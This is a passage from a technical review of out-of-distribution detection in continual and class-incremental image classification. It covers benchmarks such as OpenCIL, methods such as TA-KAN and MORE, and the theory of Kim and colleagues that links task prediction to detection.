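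The Weibull method had a similar but smaller advantage when used to choose which old images to keep. A network trained on 1,500 images selected this way reached 53.3% with or without corruption in the dataset. Random selection gave 51.4% on clean data and 51.0% with corruption.

The upper limit of 0.95 could make the learner ignore images from completely new classes, because these may lie as far from the known classes as the badly damaged images it excludes. This didn't matter in the experiment, where every image belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but it matters for a system such as the later BOWL learner, which has to learn from the novelties it detects.

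### The order of the tasks

Mundt and colleagues also used the outlier probability to choose the order in which to add classes. They averaged it over the images of each class not yet added, then added either the most similar or the most dissimilar classes next. They tested both orders on CIFAR-100, adding two classes at a time, and compared them with random order and the dataset's own order.

In this experiment, the network kept all its old training data, so forgetting had little effect. Adding classes in random order or in the dataset's order gave similar accuracy. Adding dissimilar classes first improved accuracy by several points, even at the end of training, while adding similar classes first lowered it throughout. The largest gap between orders was about ten points. The pattern was much the same on spoken digits, where the network relied on generated examples of old classes.

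Part of the gap partway through the sequence arises because the networks are tested on different classes, and some classes are easier to tell apart. A network that has learned apples and lawnmowers faces an easier test than one that has learned apples and pears. The networks all classify the same 100 classes only after the last task, so the final difference is the best evidence that order affects learning itself.

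These results show that five random orders are too few to conclude that order doesn't matter. They don't invalidate comparisons that average over random orders, since random order did about as well as the usual one. Order would also affect a test of novelty, because it determines which classes are still unknown after each task and how closely they resemble the known ones.

### How hard the unknowns were

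All the rejection tests took their unknown inputs from another dataset, and most of these inputs were very different from the training images. The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to their classes. MNIST and FashionMNIST are greyscale, while CIFAR-10 and the house numbers are in colour. Mundt and colleagues resized the images and gave them all three colour channels, but a greyscale image still has three identical channels. A network trained on clothing could therefore reject a photograph partly because the photograph is in colour.

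The two most similar datasets are house numbers and handwritten digits (MNIST), which both contain the digits 0 to 9. A learner trained on house numbers therefore rejects MNIST because of covariate shift, not new classes. Mundt and colleagues want a learner to recognise both kinds of change, so they can fairly count this as a success. For someone who wants a digit reader that works on any style of digit, the 100% rejection rate in the table would be a complete failure.

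The same data could easily have provided a harder test. For example, after the network had learned the first two clothing classes, the other eight could have served as unknowns. Their images have the same size, colour and background as the known images, so the network would have had to distinguish them by the clothing itself.

In the experiment on task order, when the network started with apples and aquarium fish, it ranked pears and either whales or sharks as the most similar classes. The same method would be most likely to accept images of these classes as known. This suggests that near-OOD classes would be harder to reject than the unrelated datasets, though the ranking doesn't show how many pears would pass at a given threshold. Hard unknowns also lowered AUROC for the ordinary classifiers that Vaze and colleagues tested.

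The tests support the claim that a latent-space boundary can reject unrelated data that a confident classifier would accept, but how well it rejects similar new classes is still unknown. Later benchmarks compare many detectors on class-incremental learners under harder conditions.

### The CLEVA-Compass

In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) turned from proposing better tests to asking researchers to disclose which tests they had run. They argue that no single set of requirements can suit every use of continual learning, so they offer a one-page diagram that shows what a method was designed to handle and what its experiments measured. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2022.

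The inner part is a star with 11 points, each representing a property of the method, such as whether it works without task labels, stores old examples, chooses its own data or task order, or handles an open world. A mark on the inner circle means the method does this using labels, and one on the outer circle means it does so without them. A point with no mark means the paper doesn't address that property.

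The outer part lists 15 things that a paper may report:

- **Training:** data per task, task order, number of optimisation steps, and the amounts of stored and generated data.
- **Cost:** parameters, memory, computing time, arithmetic operations and communication.
- **Results:** accuracy on each task, forgetting, forward transfer, backward transfer and openness.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on later tasks, and backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier ones.

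Mundt and colleagues filled in the diagram for five methods that had been tested on similar image datasets. Only two had a mark for the open world: OSAKA, which may encounter unknown classes during its sequence, and their own variational autoencoder. A table of forgetting scores would not show this difference. They stress that more marks don't make a method better, and that authors should mark only what they have tested.

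However, the diagram requires too little information about novelty. A paper can report openness either with Scheirer and colleagues' class-counting formula, which is a poor guide to difficulty, or as the probability that an input is unknown. Neither figure shows how similar the unknowns were to the known classes or how many the system rejected. A network trained on clothing and tested on house numbers could get the same open-world mark as one tested on new types of clothing. Adding the source of the unknowns and a measure such as FPR95 would make the mark much more informative.

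Mundt and colleagues provided a template, a graphical program and a public repository, which initially held the five example methods. It is unclear how many researchers have used them since. *Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives* (2023) cites the compass, but a citation doesn't show that authors fill one in for their own methods. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also profiles methods on several dimensions, but with a different scheme. One of its three dimensions is where a system stores what it learns, such as in the model's parameters or an external memory.

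## Benchmarks that pair class-incremental learners with detectors

The rejection tests by Mundt and colleagues did not show what happens to a detector as its network learns task after task. Three newer benchmarks test this by pairing class-incremental learners with detectors and repeating the test as the task sequence goes on. They differ in the source of their unknown images. *OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses six outside datasets. Gupta and colleagues use the classes of all later tasks, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) uses only the classes of the next task.

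| Unknown images | Known classes from | Learners | Old images a learner may store | Tests in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six outside datasets | CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 4 | 2,000 or 20,000 | 10 |
| All later tasks | CIFAR-100 | 15 | up to 2,000 | 9 |
| Next task only | Birds, ImageNet-R, CIFAR-100 | 1, with several final layers | none | 9 |

When the unknown inputs come from later tasks, none are left after the last task, so the finished learner can be tested only on outside datasets.

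### Six outside datasets

OpenCIL first appeared in 2024, and the figures below are from that version. It combines four learners with 15 detectors. All four learners keep a replay buffer. One is iCaRL, and the other three add different remedies for forgetting:

- BiC trains a small extra layer to correct the logits of new classes.
- WA rescales the classifier's weights for new classes.
- FOSTER expands the network for each task and then compresses it again.

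For CIFAR-100, the near unknowns are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far unknowns are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near unknowns are four collections of photographs, and the far unknowns are textures and handwritten digits.

Nine of the detectors are post-hoc and score images with the learner as it stands after each task. Some of these need statistics from the training data, which they take from the current task and the buffer. The other six detectors need training, so Miao and colleagues fit them in as follows:

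1. After each task, freeze the learner's feature layers and its classifier.
2. Add a second classifier that uses the same features.
3. Train the second classifier for ten passes on the current task and the buffer, using the detector's own training method.
4. Name the class with the original classifier, and compute the detection score with the second one.

The original classifier never changes, so a learner has the same accuracy with every detector. Miao and colleagues conclude that the trained detectors often beat the post-hoc ones. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, and excluding the benchmark's own method, the trained detectors' average AUROC was 0.6 to 2.3 points higher for three learners and 1.3 points lower for WA. But the post-hoc average includes some weak detectors. The plain energy score, which is post-hoc, matched or beat the trained detectors' average for every learner except iCaRL,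 so the extra training seems to have helped very little.

### Old classes mistaken for unknowns

Miao and colleagues found two biases that grow as the sequence gets longer. Networks become less confident about images from old classes, often less confident than they are about unknown images, so a detector rejects the old classes. Networks also assign unknown images to the newest classes with high confidence, so a detector accepts them.

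Both biases follow from an imbalance in the training data. When a network starts the tenth task of CIFAR-100, the buffer's 2,000 images cover 90 old classes, or about 22 images per class, while each new class has 500. Training therefore raises the logits of new classes far more often than those of old ones.

This recency bias affects FPR95 by changing the threshold. Suppose 95% of images from new classes score above 0.8, and 30% of unknown images do too. If images from old classes score lower, the threshold may have to drop to 0.5 to accept 95% of them, and 60% of the unknown images might then pass. FPR95 would be 30% for new classes and 60% for old ones, although the unknown images and their scores are the same.

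The benchmark's own method, Bi-directional Energy Regularization (BER), trains the second classifier to counteract both biases. One part blends pairs of new-class images and treats the blends as artificial unknowns, so that the classifier learns to separate their energy from that of real images. The other part blends stored old-class images with new-class images and regulates the energy of these blends, so that the detector rejects fewer old-class images.

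| Learner | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, BER | ImageNet, energy | ImageNet, BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.4 / 83.7 | 74.2 / 78.9 | 65.6 / 91.9 | 68.8 / 87.5 |
| BiC | 69.8 / 82.0 | 71.8 / 77.8 | 70.2 / 89.6 | 71.9 / 86.8 |
| WA | 73.0 / 81.2 | 76.8 / 75.6 | 66.6 / 92.2 | 69.1 / 87.6 |
| FOSTER | 75.8 / 77.2 | 76.4 / 74.6 | 69.4 / 90.5 | 70.5 / 87.4 |

*AUROC / FPR95 in percent, averaged over the six unknown datasets and ten tests.*

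BER had the best average in every column, but its AUROC was always less than a point above that of the next best detector. With shorter or longer sequences, it sometimes scored below the post-hoc methods ODIN, NNGuide or ReAct. Even the best combination in the table accepted about three quarters of the unknown images as known.

BER helped iCaRL most on the datasets meant to be far from the known classes. It raised the energy score's AUROC by about five or six points on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. On the two near datasets, it raised AUROC by 0.9 points from 70.7% on CIFAR-10 and by 3.1 points from 72.7% on TinyImageNet. Without BER, the energy score did worse on house numbers and textures than on either near dataset, with AUROCs of 62.6% and 56.2%. FPR95 on house numbers was 96.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

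More accurate learners were usually better at detection on CIFAR-100, where FOSTER was best at both classification and detection. On ImageNet, WA was more accurate than BiC (52.2% against 49.6%) but had a lower average AUROC over all detectors (67.0% against 69.4%). Splitting ImageNet into 20 tasks instead of five lowered average AUROC by five to eight points, depending on the learner.

Within a sequence, AUROC fell quickly over the first few tasks and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling. Part of the AUROC decline may come from the test data rather than the learner. The unknown images come from the same datasets throughout, but some of them can stop being unknown as the learner is taught more classes. The zebra pictures in Textures, for example, are valid unknowns only until the learner is taught zebras.

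### All later tasks as unknowns

Gupta and colleagues took both known and unknown images from CIFAR-100, which avoids differences between datasets. They paired 15 learners with 14 post-hoc detectors, then trained six of the learners with three methods that prepare a network for unknowns. Altogether they tested 462 combinations.

They also included a network trained on all the data from earlier tasks along with the new data. This joint training shows how hard detection is when nothing causes the learner to forget. The first column of results in the table below compares it with six continual learners. ER-ACE is a form of replay that limits sudden changes to the features of old classes, and DynamicER adds new feature layers for each task. LwF ("learning without forgetting") stores no images and instead trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs.

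| Learner | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | PixMix | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 76.3 / 74.5 | 72.6 / 76.9 | 77.3 / 76.5 | 76.4 / 75.9 |
| BiC | 62.0 / 64.7 | 55.9 / 72.1 | 63.2 / 67.9 | 37.8 / 66.9 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 / 58.3 | 66.5 / 60.8 | 64.0 / 59.9 | 59.7 / 58.9 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 / 62.8 | 24.9 / 55.2 | 62.0 / 65.7 | 41.2 / 62.4 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 / 65.5 | 50.7 / 66.1 | 55.0 / 65.8 | 57.2 / 66.1 |
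| Replay | 54.4 / 64.8 | 54.1 / 71.7 | 56.5 / 68.0 | 56.8 / 68.5 |
| LwF | 45.6 / 61.3 | 26.3 / 59.4 | 47.3 / 64.4 | 42.5 / 60.6 |

*Average incremental accuracy / AUROC with the softmax probability, in percent, for ten tasks.*

With joint training, AUROC was only 74.5%, and the six continual learners scored 9 to 16 points lower. More than half of each learner's shortfall from a perfect AUROC would therefore remain if it forgot nothing. Forgetting matters more in longer sequences, though. As the number of tasks rose from 5 to 10 to 20, AUROC stayed at about 74% with joint training but fell from 67.7% to 62.8% to 56.1% for iCaRL and from 63.9% to 58.3% to 54.0% for DynamicER. The mixtures of known and unknown classes can't explain this decline, because the jointly trained network was tested on the same ones.

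Accuracy did not predict detection performance well. DynamicER was 14 points more accurate than LwF, but LwF's AUROC was three points higher, and LwF also had the higher AUROC with 5 and 20 tasks. Across the six learners, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was about 0.13, far below the correlations that Vaze and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers. Gupta and colleagues conclude that an accurate learner is necessary for good detection but not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong, because MIR, another replay method, was about as inaccurate as LwF, yet they list it among the learners that gave relatively strong results with most detectors.

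### Simple scores and outdated averages

Softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and entropy were the most reliable detectors across learners. OpenMax and Mahalanobis distance did much worse in almost every combination. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the way continual training changes a network's features. A detector that compares an image with the average features of each class needs those averages to be up to date, while softmax probability depends only on the current network.

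Their procedure makes this problem hard to avoid. After each task, they add the new classes' averages to the Mahalanobis detector and update its covariance matrix, but don't recompute the old classes' averages. Suppose the average for "apple" is 2 on some feature after task 1, and later training moves that average to 5. The detector still measures distances from 2, so real apples are scored as unfamiliar.

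The Mahalanobis distance was also the weakest detector with joint training. The joint network's features also change with each task, so if the procedure was the same, its old averages would have been out of date too. In that case, the poor result is evidence against using outdated averages more than against the Mahalanobis distance. Recomputing the averages from all the stored data would show how much of the drop in performance comes from outdated averages.

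The Mahalanobis distance did best with iCaRL, where its AUROC was 12% higher than with joint training. iCaRL classifies images by comparing them with class averages, which may encourage features that suit a distance-based detector. Gupta and colleagues also note that the distance works well with a learner that protects the parameters used by earlier tasks, which keeps old features nearly unchanged.

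### The price of training on outliers

Outlier Exposure gave the largest improvements in detection in the table, but the loss of accuracy varied widely between learners. BiC gained 7.4 points of AUROC and lost 6.2 points of accuracy. Simple replay gained almost as much AUROC and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy. iCaRL lost 33 points of accuracy, and its AUROC also fell.

DynamicER's accuracy rose by almost seven points and its detection improved slightly. Outlier Exposure therefore does not always reduce accuracy, although it did for most learners. A continual learner already has to balance new classes against old ones, and Outlier Exposure adds a third requirement, low confidence on unrelated images. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learners with a replay buffer or separate parts for each task can sometimes meet all three.

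The gains may also depend on the outliers used. These were 300,000 small web images, of the kind that worked well in Wang and colleagues' tests on small images.

PixMix, which blends the training images with pictures of fractals, was safer, improving AUROC for all six learners and accuracy for all but ER-ACE. LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training, improved both measures for simple replay but lowered accuracy by 24 points for BiC and 17 for iCaRL. These results are a reason to choose the learner and training method together, since a method that helps one learner can sharply reduce another's accuracy.

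### The next task as the unknown

Udayangani and colleagues test each learner just before a new task, using that task's classes as the unknowns. They store no old images, which rules out detectors that need statistics from earlier data. Their learner uses a frozen, pretrained vision transformer. For each task, it learns small sets of extra inputs to the transformer, called prompts, and trains a final layer that all tasks share.

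To study recency bias, researchers trained a network on four tasks in sequence and compared each task's classes separately with the unknown classes. FPR95 was considerably higher for the older tasks. The transformer was frozen, so its features did not change, and the bias must arise in the parts that kept learning, including the final layer.

Udayangani and colleagues base their final layer on a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each feature, whereas an ordinary final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each of their curves is a weighted sum of bell curves with evenly spaced centres. Training on new images mainly changes the weights of the bell curves near those images' feature values, so it does less than ordinary training to disturb the parts of the curve that old classes use.

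Their improvement, TA-KAN, gives older tasks narrower bell curves. If a feature has the value z, a bell curve centred at c responds with

exp(−(z − c)² / [2(αs)²])

where s is the spacing between centres and α sets the width. In most experiments, α increases in equal steps from 0.5 for the first task to 1 for the last. A feature value one spacing from the centre produces 61% of the maximum response when α is 1, but only 14% when α is 0.5. Narrow curves therefore react more strongly to small differences between an unknown bird and a species from an old task. They also react more strongly to differences between birds of the same species, which is why newer tasks keep wider curves.

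The learner isn't told which task an image belongs to, so it has to guess before choosing a width. During training, it learns several vectors called keys for each task. At test time, it finds the key most similar to the image's features and uses the width for that key's task. (Other systems work in the opposite direction and use detection to infer the task.)

The same similarity also adjusts the detection score:

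score = maximum softmax probability × (1 + highest similarity to any key) / 2

An image with a softmax probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.54. An image scores high only if it resembles both a known class and a known task. Udayangani and colleagues call this adjustment "guidance".

The table shows results on CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species, at the last test in each sequence.

| Final layer | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
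|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.9 / 66.2 | 68.4 / 71.9 | 61.7 / 67.9 |
| KAN | 81.6 / 59.7 | 78.3 / 71.1 | 75.2 / 59.7 |
| TA-KAN | 80.9 / 52.1 | 77.5 / 70.6 | 75.7 / 51.4 |
| TA-KAN with guidance | 80.9 / 48.7 | 77.5 / 68.3 | 75.7 / 50.5 |

*Accuracy / FPR95 in percent.*

With five tasks, FPR95 fell from 66.2% with the linear layer to 48.7% with the full method. The KAN layer accounted for 6.5 points of the drop, the task-dependent widths for 7.5 and guidance for 3.4. MORE, an earlier method that kept 1,000 old images, had an FPR95 of 67.0%, so storing data doesn't guarantee better detection.

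Changing the score alone gave some of the improvement. Using the maximum logit instead of the softmax probability brought the linear layer's FPR95 to 59.4% with 5 tasks. With 10 tasks, a plain KAN layer with the maximum logit reached 57.0%, compared with 68.3% for the full method, and did slightly better than TA-KAN with the maximum logit. The full method still had the lowest FPR95 with 5 and 20 tasks.

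Using narrow curves for every task separates the effect of narrowness from that of adapting the width to each task's age. Averaged over the three sequence lengths, FPR95 at the last test was 63.5% for the ordinary KAN layer, 60.1% with narrow curves throughout and 58.0% with TA-KAN. The narrow curves lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 76.1%, while TA-KAN's accuracy was 78.0%. Adapting the width therefore helps mainly by preserving accuracy, though it also improves detection somewhat.

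Gains were smaller on the other datasets. On ImageNet-R with five tasks, FPR95 fell from 42.7% with the linear layer to 39.7% with the full method. That dataset contains unusual renditions of known classes, which may be scored as unfamiliar when the curves are narrow. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, FPR95 fell from 36.5% to 34.5%, but an earlier method that only corrects the KAN layer's confidence did slightly better, at 34.0%.

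TA-KAN also requires the number of tasks in advance to set its widths. Udayangani and colleagues suggest giving any additional tasks the full width, but those tasks would then lack the protection that older tasks are supposed to get.

Another recent method involves no training. In *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse*, Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2026) use a frozen pretrained network to calculate a feature space in which each class clusters tightly around its mean. They report better continual detection than earlier methods.

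### The same learner on different tests

OpenCIL and the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues overlap enough for a rough comparison. Both tested iCaRL and BiC on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-32 network, a buffer of 2,000 images and the softmax probability as the detection score. Average AUROC for iCaRL was 67.8% against outside datasets and 62.8% against later tasks. For BiC, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Later tasks were harder to detect for both learners, but by less than the usual distinction between near and far unknowns would suggest.

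In Udayangani and colleagues' tests, the linear layer had an AUROC of 89.3% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The order of classes is random, so the next task's ten classes should be about as hard to detect, on average, as those of all later tasks together. The pretrained transformer is therefore a more likely reason for the high figure than an easier next task, especially if the transformer saw the supposedly unknown classes in pretraining.

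### Equal splits

OpenCIL is the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues criticise for its equal split, but that description isn't quite accurate. OpenCIL keeps the ratio constant over the sequence by adding unknown images as the number of known ones grows:

unknown images after task t = size of the outside dataset × t / number of tasks

The share of images that are unknowns depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-100, it is 50% when the unknowns come from CIFAR-10, 36% when they are textures and 77% when they are scenes. For ImageNet, it is only 4% when the unknowns come from ImageNet-O.

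In Gupta and colleagues' own ten-task test, the share falls from 90% to 10%, which is also hardly realistic for most systems. Their objection matters little for AUROC and FPR95 but applies to OpenCIL's third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

Udayangani and colleagues also appear to use an equal split of known and unknown images in their bird results. Their formal description pools all the known tasks. With 20 tasks, the last test would then have 190 known species and 10 unknown ones, so only about 5% of the images would be unknown. But they report an area under the precision-recall curve of 85.1% for unknown images, with an AUROC of 84.8%. That precision-recall figure would be very unlikely if unknowns were so rare, and is about what one would expect from an equal split. They also define the last-test figures as averages over all the tasks seen so far. They therefore seem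 to have compared each known task separately with the unknown one.

FPR95 uses a separate threshold for each comparison, but a deployed system has to use a single threshold unless it can tell which task an image belongs to. This matters because recency bias makes the best threshold differ between old and new tasks.

The equal split also makes it hard to see how many alarms are false. With 20 tasks, FPR95 was 50.5%, and only about 34% of alarms would be correct if all 200 species appeared equally often.

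### Averages over the sequence

An average over all the tests in a sequence can give some classes much more influence than others. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, the classes of task 10 are unknown in all nine tests, and in the last of these they are the only unknowns. The classes of task 2 are unknown only once, when they share that role with eight other tasks. For average AUROC, the weight of task 10 among the unknowns is

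(1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) / 9 ≈ 31%

while the weight of task 2 is (1/9) / 9, or about 1%. Among the known classes, task 1 has 31% of the weight and task 9 has 1%. A single class order could therefore give a misleading result if its first or last task happened to be unusually hard. Gupta and colleagues average over three orders, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When only the next task is unknown, each task from 2 to 10 counts equally among the unknowns.

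Reporting only the last test avoids the uneven weights but relies on a single set of unknown classes in each sequence. For the linear layer on birds, FPR95 at the last test was 66.2% with 5 tasks, 71.9% with 10 and 67.9% with 20, which suggests that 10 tasks are hardest. Averaged over all tests in each sequence, it was 54.1%, 60.0% and 63.4%, which suggests that detection gets steadily harder with more tasks. Udayangani and colleagues used three random class orders, so the last tests with 20 tasks included at most 30 unknown species.

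The choice between last-test and average figures also changes the size of their main result. With five tasks, the full method lowered FPR95 by 17.4 points at the last test but by only 5.6 points on average, from 54.1% to 48.5%. A method that corrects recency bias would be expected to help more late in the sequence, because early tests have few old classes to protect. But with ten tasks, the task-dependent widths alone gave a slightly worse average than an ordinary KAN layer, 58.3% against 57.8%. Over all three sequence lengths, using narrow curves for every task gave a lower average FPR95 than TA-KAN, 54.3% against 55.2%. A user who needs reliable detection throughout the sequence would therefore have less reason to choose TA-KAN than the last-test figures suggest.

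## Class-incremental learning treated as a detection problem

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* that a class-incremental learner needs out-of-distribution detection even when every test image belongs to a known class. To choose among the classes of ten tasks, the learner must in effect work out which task an image comes from, and so recognise that the image doesn't belong to the other nine. Benchmarks that pair learners with detectors instead treat detection as an addition to classification.

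### The task and the class within it

Suppose a learner is taught cats and dogs in task 1, then ducks and frogs in task 2. Each image belongs to one class and each class to one task, so the probability of a class splits into two factors:

P(duck | image) = P(task 2 | image) × P(duck | image, task 2)

Kim and colleagues call the first factor task-id prediction and the second within-task prediction. If the learner gives task 2 a probability of 0.8, and gives "duck" a probability of 0.9 assuming the input belongs to task 2, the overall probability of "duck" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

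The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the two losses add:

−log 0.72 = −log 0.8 − log 0.9

The task loss is 0.223 and the within-task loss is 0.105, for a total of 0.329 after rounding. The theorem gives an upper bound on the total, but its proof shows that the two sides are equal.

This is the ordinary chain rule of probability, and it holds however the classes are grouped. Grouping them by task is useful because a continual learner sees little or no data from different tasks together, so it gets little training in telling tasks apart. HAT, a learner that protects the neurons each task relies on, classified 84.0% of CIFAR-100 images correctly in a ten-task sequence when told which task each image came from, and 41.1% without that information.

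### From task prediction to detection and back

Each task can have its own detector, which outputs the probability that an image belongs to that task. Kim and colleagues prove that good task prediction gives good detectors, and vice versa.

The first direction follows from using the learner's task probabilities as the detectors' outputs. If the learner gives three tasks probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first is correct, the first detector's loss is 0.223, the same as the task loss. The other two detectors should reject the image, and do so with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95, so their losses are 0.163 and 0.051. No detector built this way can have a higher loss than the task prediction it came from.

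To predict the task from the detectors, the learner divides each detector's output by the sum of all their outputs. Suppose the right detector accepts an image with probability 0.9 and each wrong one accepts it with probability 0.1. With three tasks, the right task gets 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%. With ten tasks, it gets 0.9 / 1.8, or 50%, although every detector is as good as before. The proven limit on the task-prediction loss likewise depends on the sum of the detectors' losses, so the detectors have to improve as tasks accumulate to keep task prediction from getting worse.

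Kim and colleagues conclude that good within-task prediction and good detection are together necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning. "Sufficient" means that if both losses are low, the total loss is low too. Detection is "necessary" only in the sense that a good learner's outputs already provide a good detector, so the designer doesn't have to build or train one separately. For example, if a learner gives the correct class a probability of 0.72, the classes of that task must have a total probability of at least 0.72, so a detector computed from those outputs has a loss of at most 0.329.

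The theorem describes a finished model, however it was trained. According to the paper, the theorem "gives no guidance on how to do it". It also takes the detectors as given, so it doesn't conflict with the results of Fang and colleagues on when detection can be learned.

### Better detectors and higher accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested the idea by giving two learners, HAT and SupSup, a stronger detector. SupSup keeps a network's weights fixed and learns which connections to use for each task. Both learners forget almost nothing when given the task each input belongs to.

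The weaker detector, ODIN, is a post-hoc method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input. The stronger one, CSI, replaces the training procedure for each task's model. It trains the network to group images of the same class together and to treat rotated copies as separate classes, which exposes it to unfamiliar inputs.

| Learner and detector | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 10 tasks |
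|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, ODIN | 82.5 / 62.6 | 77.8 / 41.2 | 75.4 / 25.8 | 71.8 / 30.0 |
| HAT, CSI | 91.2 / 87.8 | 84.5 / 63.3 | 86.5 / 54.6 | 78.5 / 47.1 |
| SupSup, ODIN | 82.4 / 62.6 | 80.6 / 46.7 | 81.6 / 36.4 | 74.6 / 36.5 |
| SupSup, CSI | 91.6 / 86.0 | 86.8 / 65.1 | 88.3 / 60.2 | 79.4 / 45.7 |

*AUROC / final accuracy in percent. AUROC measures how well each task's model separates its own images from those of the other learned tasks.*

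CSI raised accuracy by 9 to 29 points. The best replay method in the comparison, DER++, reached 53.7% on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks.

Some of this improvement did not come from better detection, because CSI also raised HAT's accuracy within each task from 84.0% to 92.0%. Dividing overall accuracy by within-task accuracy separates the two effects. Without being told the task, HAT still correctly classified about 49% of the images it could classify when told. CSI raised that share to about 69%, so most of the gain came from better task prediction.

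The evidence from ODIN is less consistent. *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the theory, applied ODIN to 13 learners on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. For 12 of them, AUROC and accuracy either both rose or both fell. But when the appendix repeats the experiment on four other task sequences, they moved in the same direction in only 38 of 52 cases and in opposite directions in 13. For HAL, a replay method, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.2% to 76.3% while accuracy rose from 32.8% to 44.8%.

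These exceptions don't contradict the theorem, which is about log loss. AUROC measures only how well each task's model ranks its own images above others, while the learner has to compare scores from different models. Suppose the model for task 1 gives its own images 0.9 and all others 0.6, and the model for task 2 gives its own images 0.5 and all others 0.1. Both models have a perfect AUROC of 1, but an image from task 2 scores 0.6 with the first model and 0.5 with the second, so the learner assigns it to task 1.

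Kim and colleagues therefore also rescaled each task's outputs, using a small store of old images to set the adjustment. This raised the average accuracy of HAT with CSI from 59.7% to 62.1% over five task sequences, and that of SupSup with CSI from 61.2% to 61.7%.

### Classes that no task has taught

In this theory, the "unknown" inputs for one task come from the known classes of another. Kim and colleagues call detecting them closed-world OOD detection. All the AUROCs in the 2022 paper measure this kind of detection, so they don't show whether the learner can reject a class it has never been taught.

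A learner could reject every image from its other tasks and still accept images of new classes. Similarly, Li and colleagues' network could tell cats from trucks but not from dogs. The 2022 paper's suggestion that continual learning and open-world learning "naturally work together" is therefore too optimistic.

The two problems also differ in what data the learner has. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that an ordinary detector is a poor choice for identifying the task because it ignores the data the learner has kept from other tasks. The paper's method uses this data to compare an image's likelihood under one task with its likelihood under the alternatives. The learner has no such data for a class that no task has taught.

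The journal version extends the theorem to untaught classes by treating everything unknown as one more task with a single class. Each detector now has to reject images from outside all the tasks as well as those from other tasks. If p(k) is the probability with which detector k accepts an image, then

P(unknown) = product of all [1 − p(k)] / (sum of all p(k) + product of all [1 − p(k)])

Suppose every detector rejects an unknown image with a probability of 90%. With three tasks, the image gets a 71% probability of being unknown. With ten tasks, this falls to 26%. "Unknown" is still more probable than any single task, but the ten tasks together get 74%. According to the journal version, a model that can detect untaught classes can also tell the learned tasks apart, but the reverse doesn't hold.

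It also tests learners on classes they have not been taught. After each task, the classes of all later tasks serve as unknowns, as in the benchmark by Gupta, Balia and colleagues. An appendix adds novel classes from different datasets. All the learners in this test use a vision transformer pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes. Kim and colleagues had removed the other 389 by hand because they resembled classes in the test datasets, a precaution that most tests with pretrained networks lack.

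MORE combines HAT's protection with a replay buffer. Each task has a separate classifier, called a head, with an extra output for "none of these classes" that is trained on stored images from other tasks. MORE also multiplies the softmax probability by a factor that is larger when the image is close to a class average in Mahalanobis distance.

| Learner | Final accuracy | AUROC, classes of later tasks |
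|---|---|---|
| MORE | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| PASS | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| DER++ | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| SupSup | 62.7% | 80.9% |
| HAT | 62.7% | 80.5% |
| MUC | 58.8% | 81.0% |
| BiC | 55.9% | 71.1% |

*Averages over five task sequences, for seven of the 14 learners.*

MORE was 8.9 points more accurate than HAT, its closest relative in the table, but its AUROC on later classes was only 1.7 points higher. Although accuracy and AUROC aren't on the same scale, the pattern resembles what Palechor and colleagues found with negative classes. Training a model to reject some classes helps most with those same classes. For MORE, those are the classes in its other tasks.

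The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about 0.89 across all 14 learners, but it falls to about 0.65 without the two that did very badly on both. That is still well above the 0.13 for the six learners in Gupta, Balia and colleagues' benchmark, perhaps because the learners here share a good pretrained network. Still, MUC was among the less accurate learners but had the second-highest average AUROC, after MORE.

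### Learning without a buffer

If training on stored images does little to help detect new classes, a learner might not need them. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025) tested this with BUILD in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. BUILD uses the same pretrained transformer and protected neurons as MORE but trains each head only on its own task. At test time, a post-hoc score from each head determines both the class and whether to reject the image. Without a buffer, BUILD doesn't have to store old data, which may be private.

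The four scores tested were softmax probability and energy, each with and without the Mahalanobis factor. The table shows the scores that worked best for each method, along with energy for a version of MORE that doesn't update the heads of earlier tasks.

| Method and score | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 5 tasks | TinyImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE, softmax and distance | 70.4 / 81.1 | 69.9 / 80.0 | not tested | not tested |
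| MORE without updates, softmax and distance | 71.7 / 80.7 | 70.2 / 78.2 | 63.4 / 81.2 | 61.9 / 81.3 |
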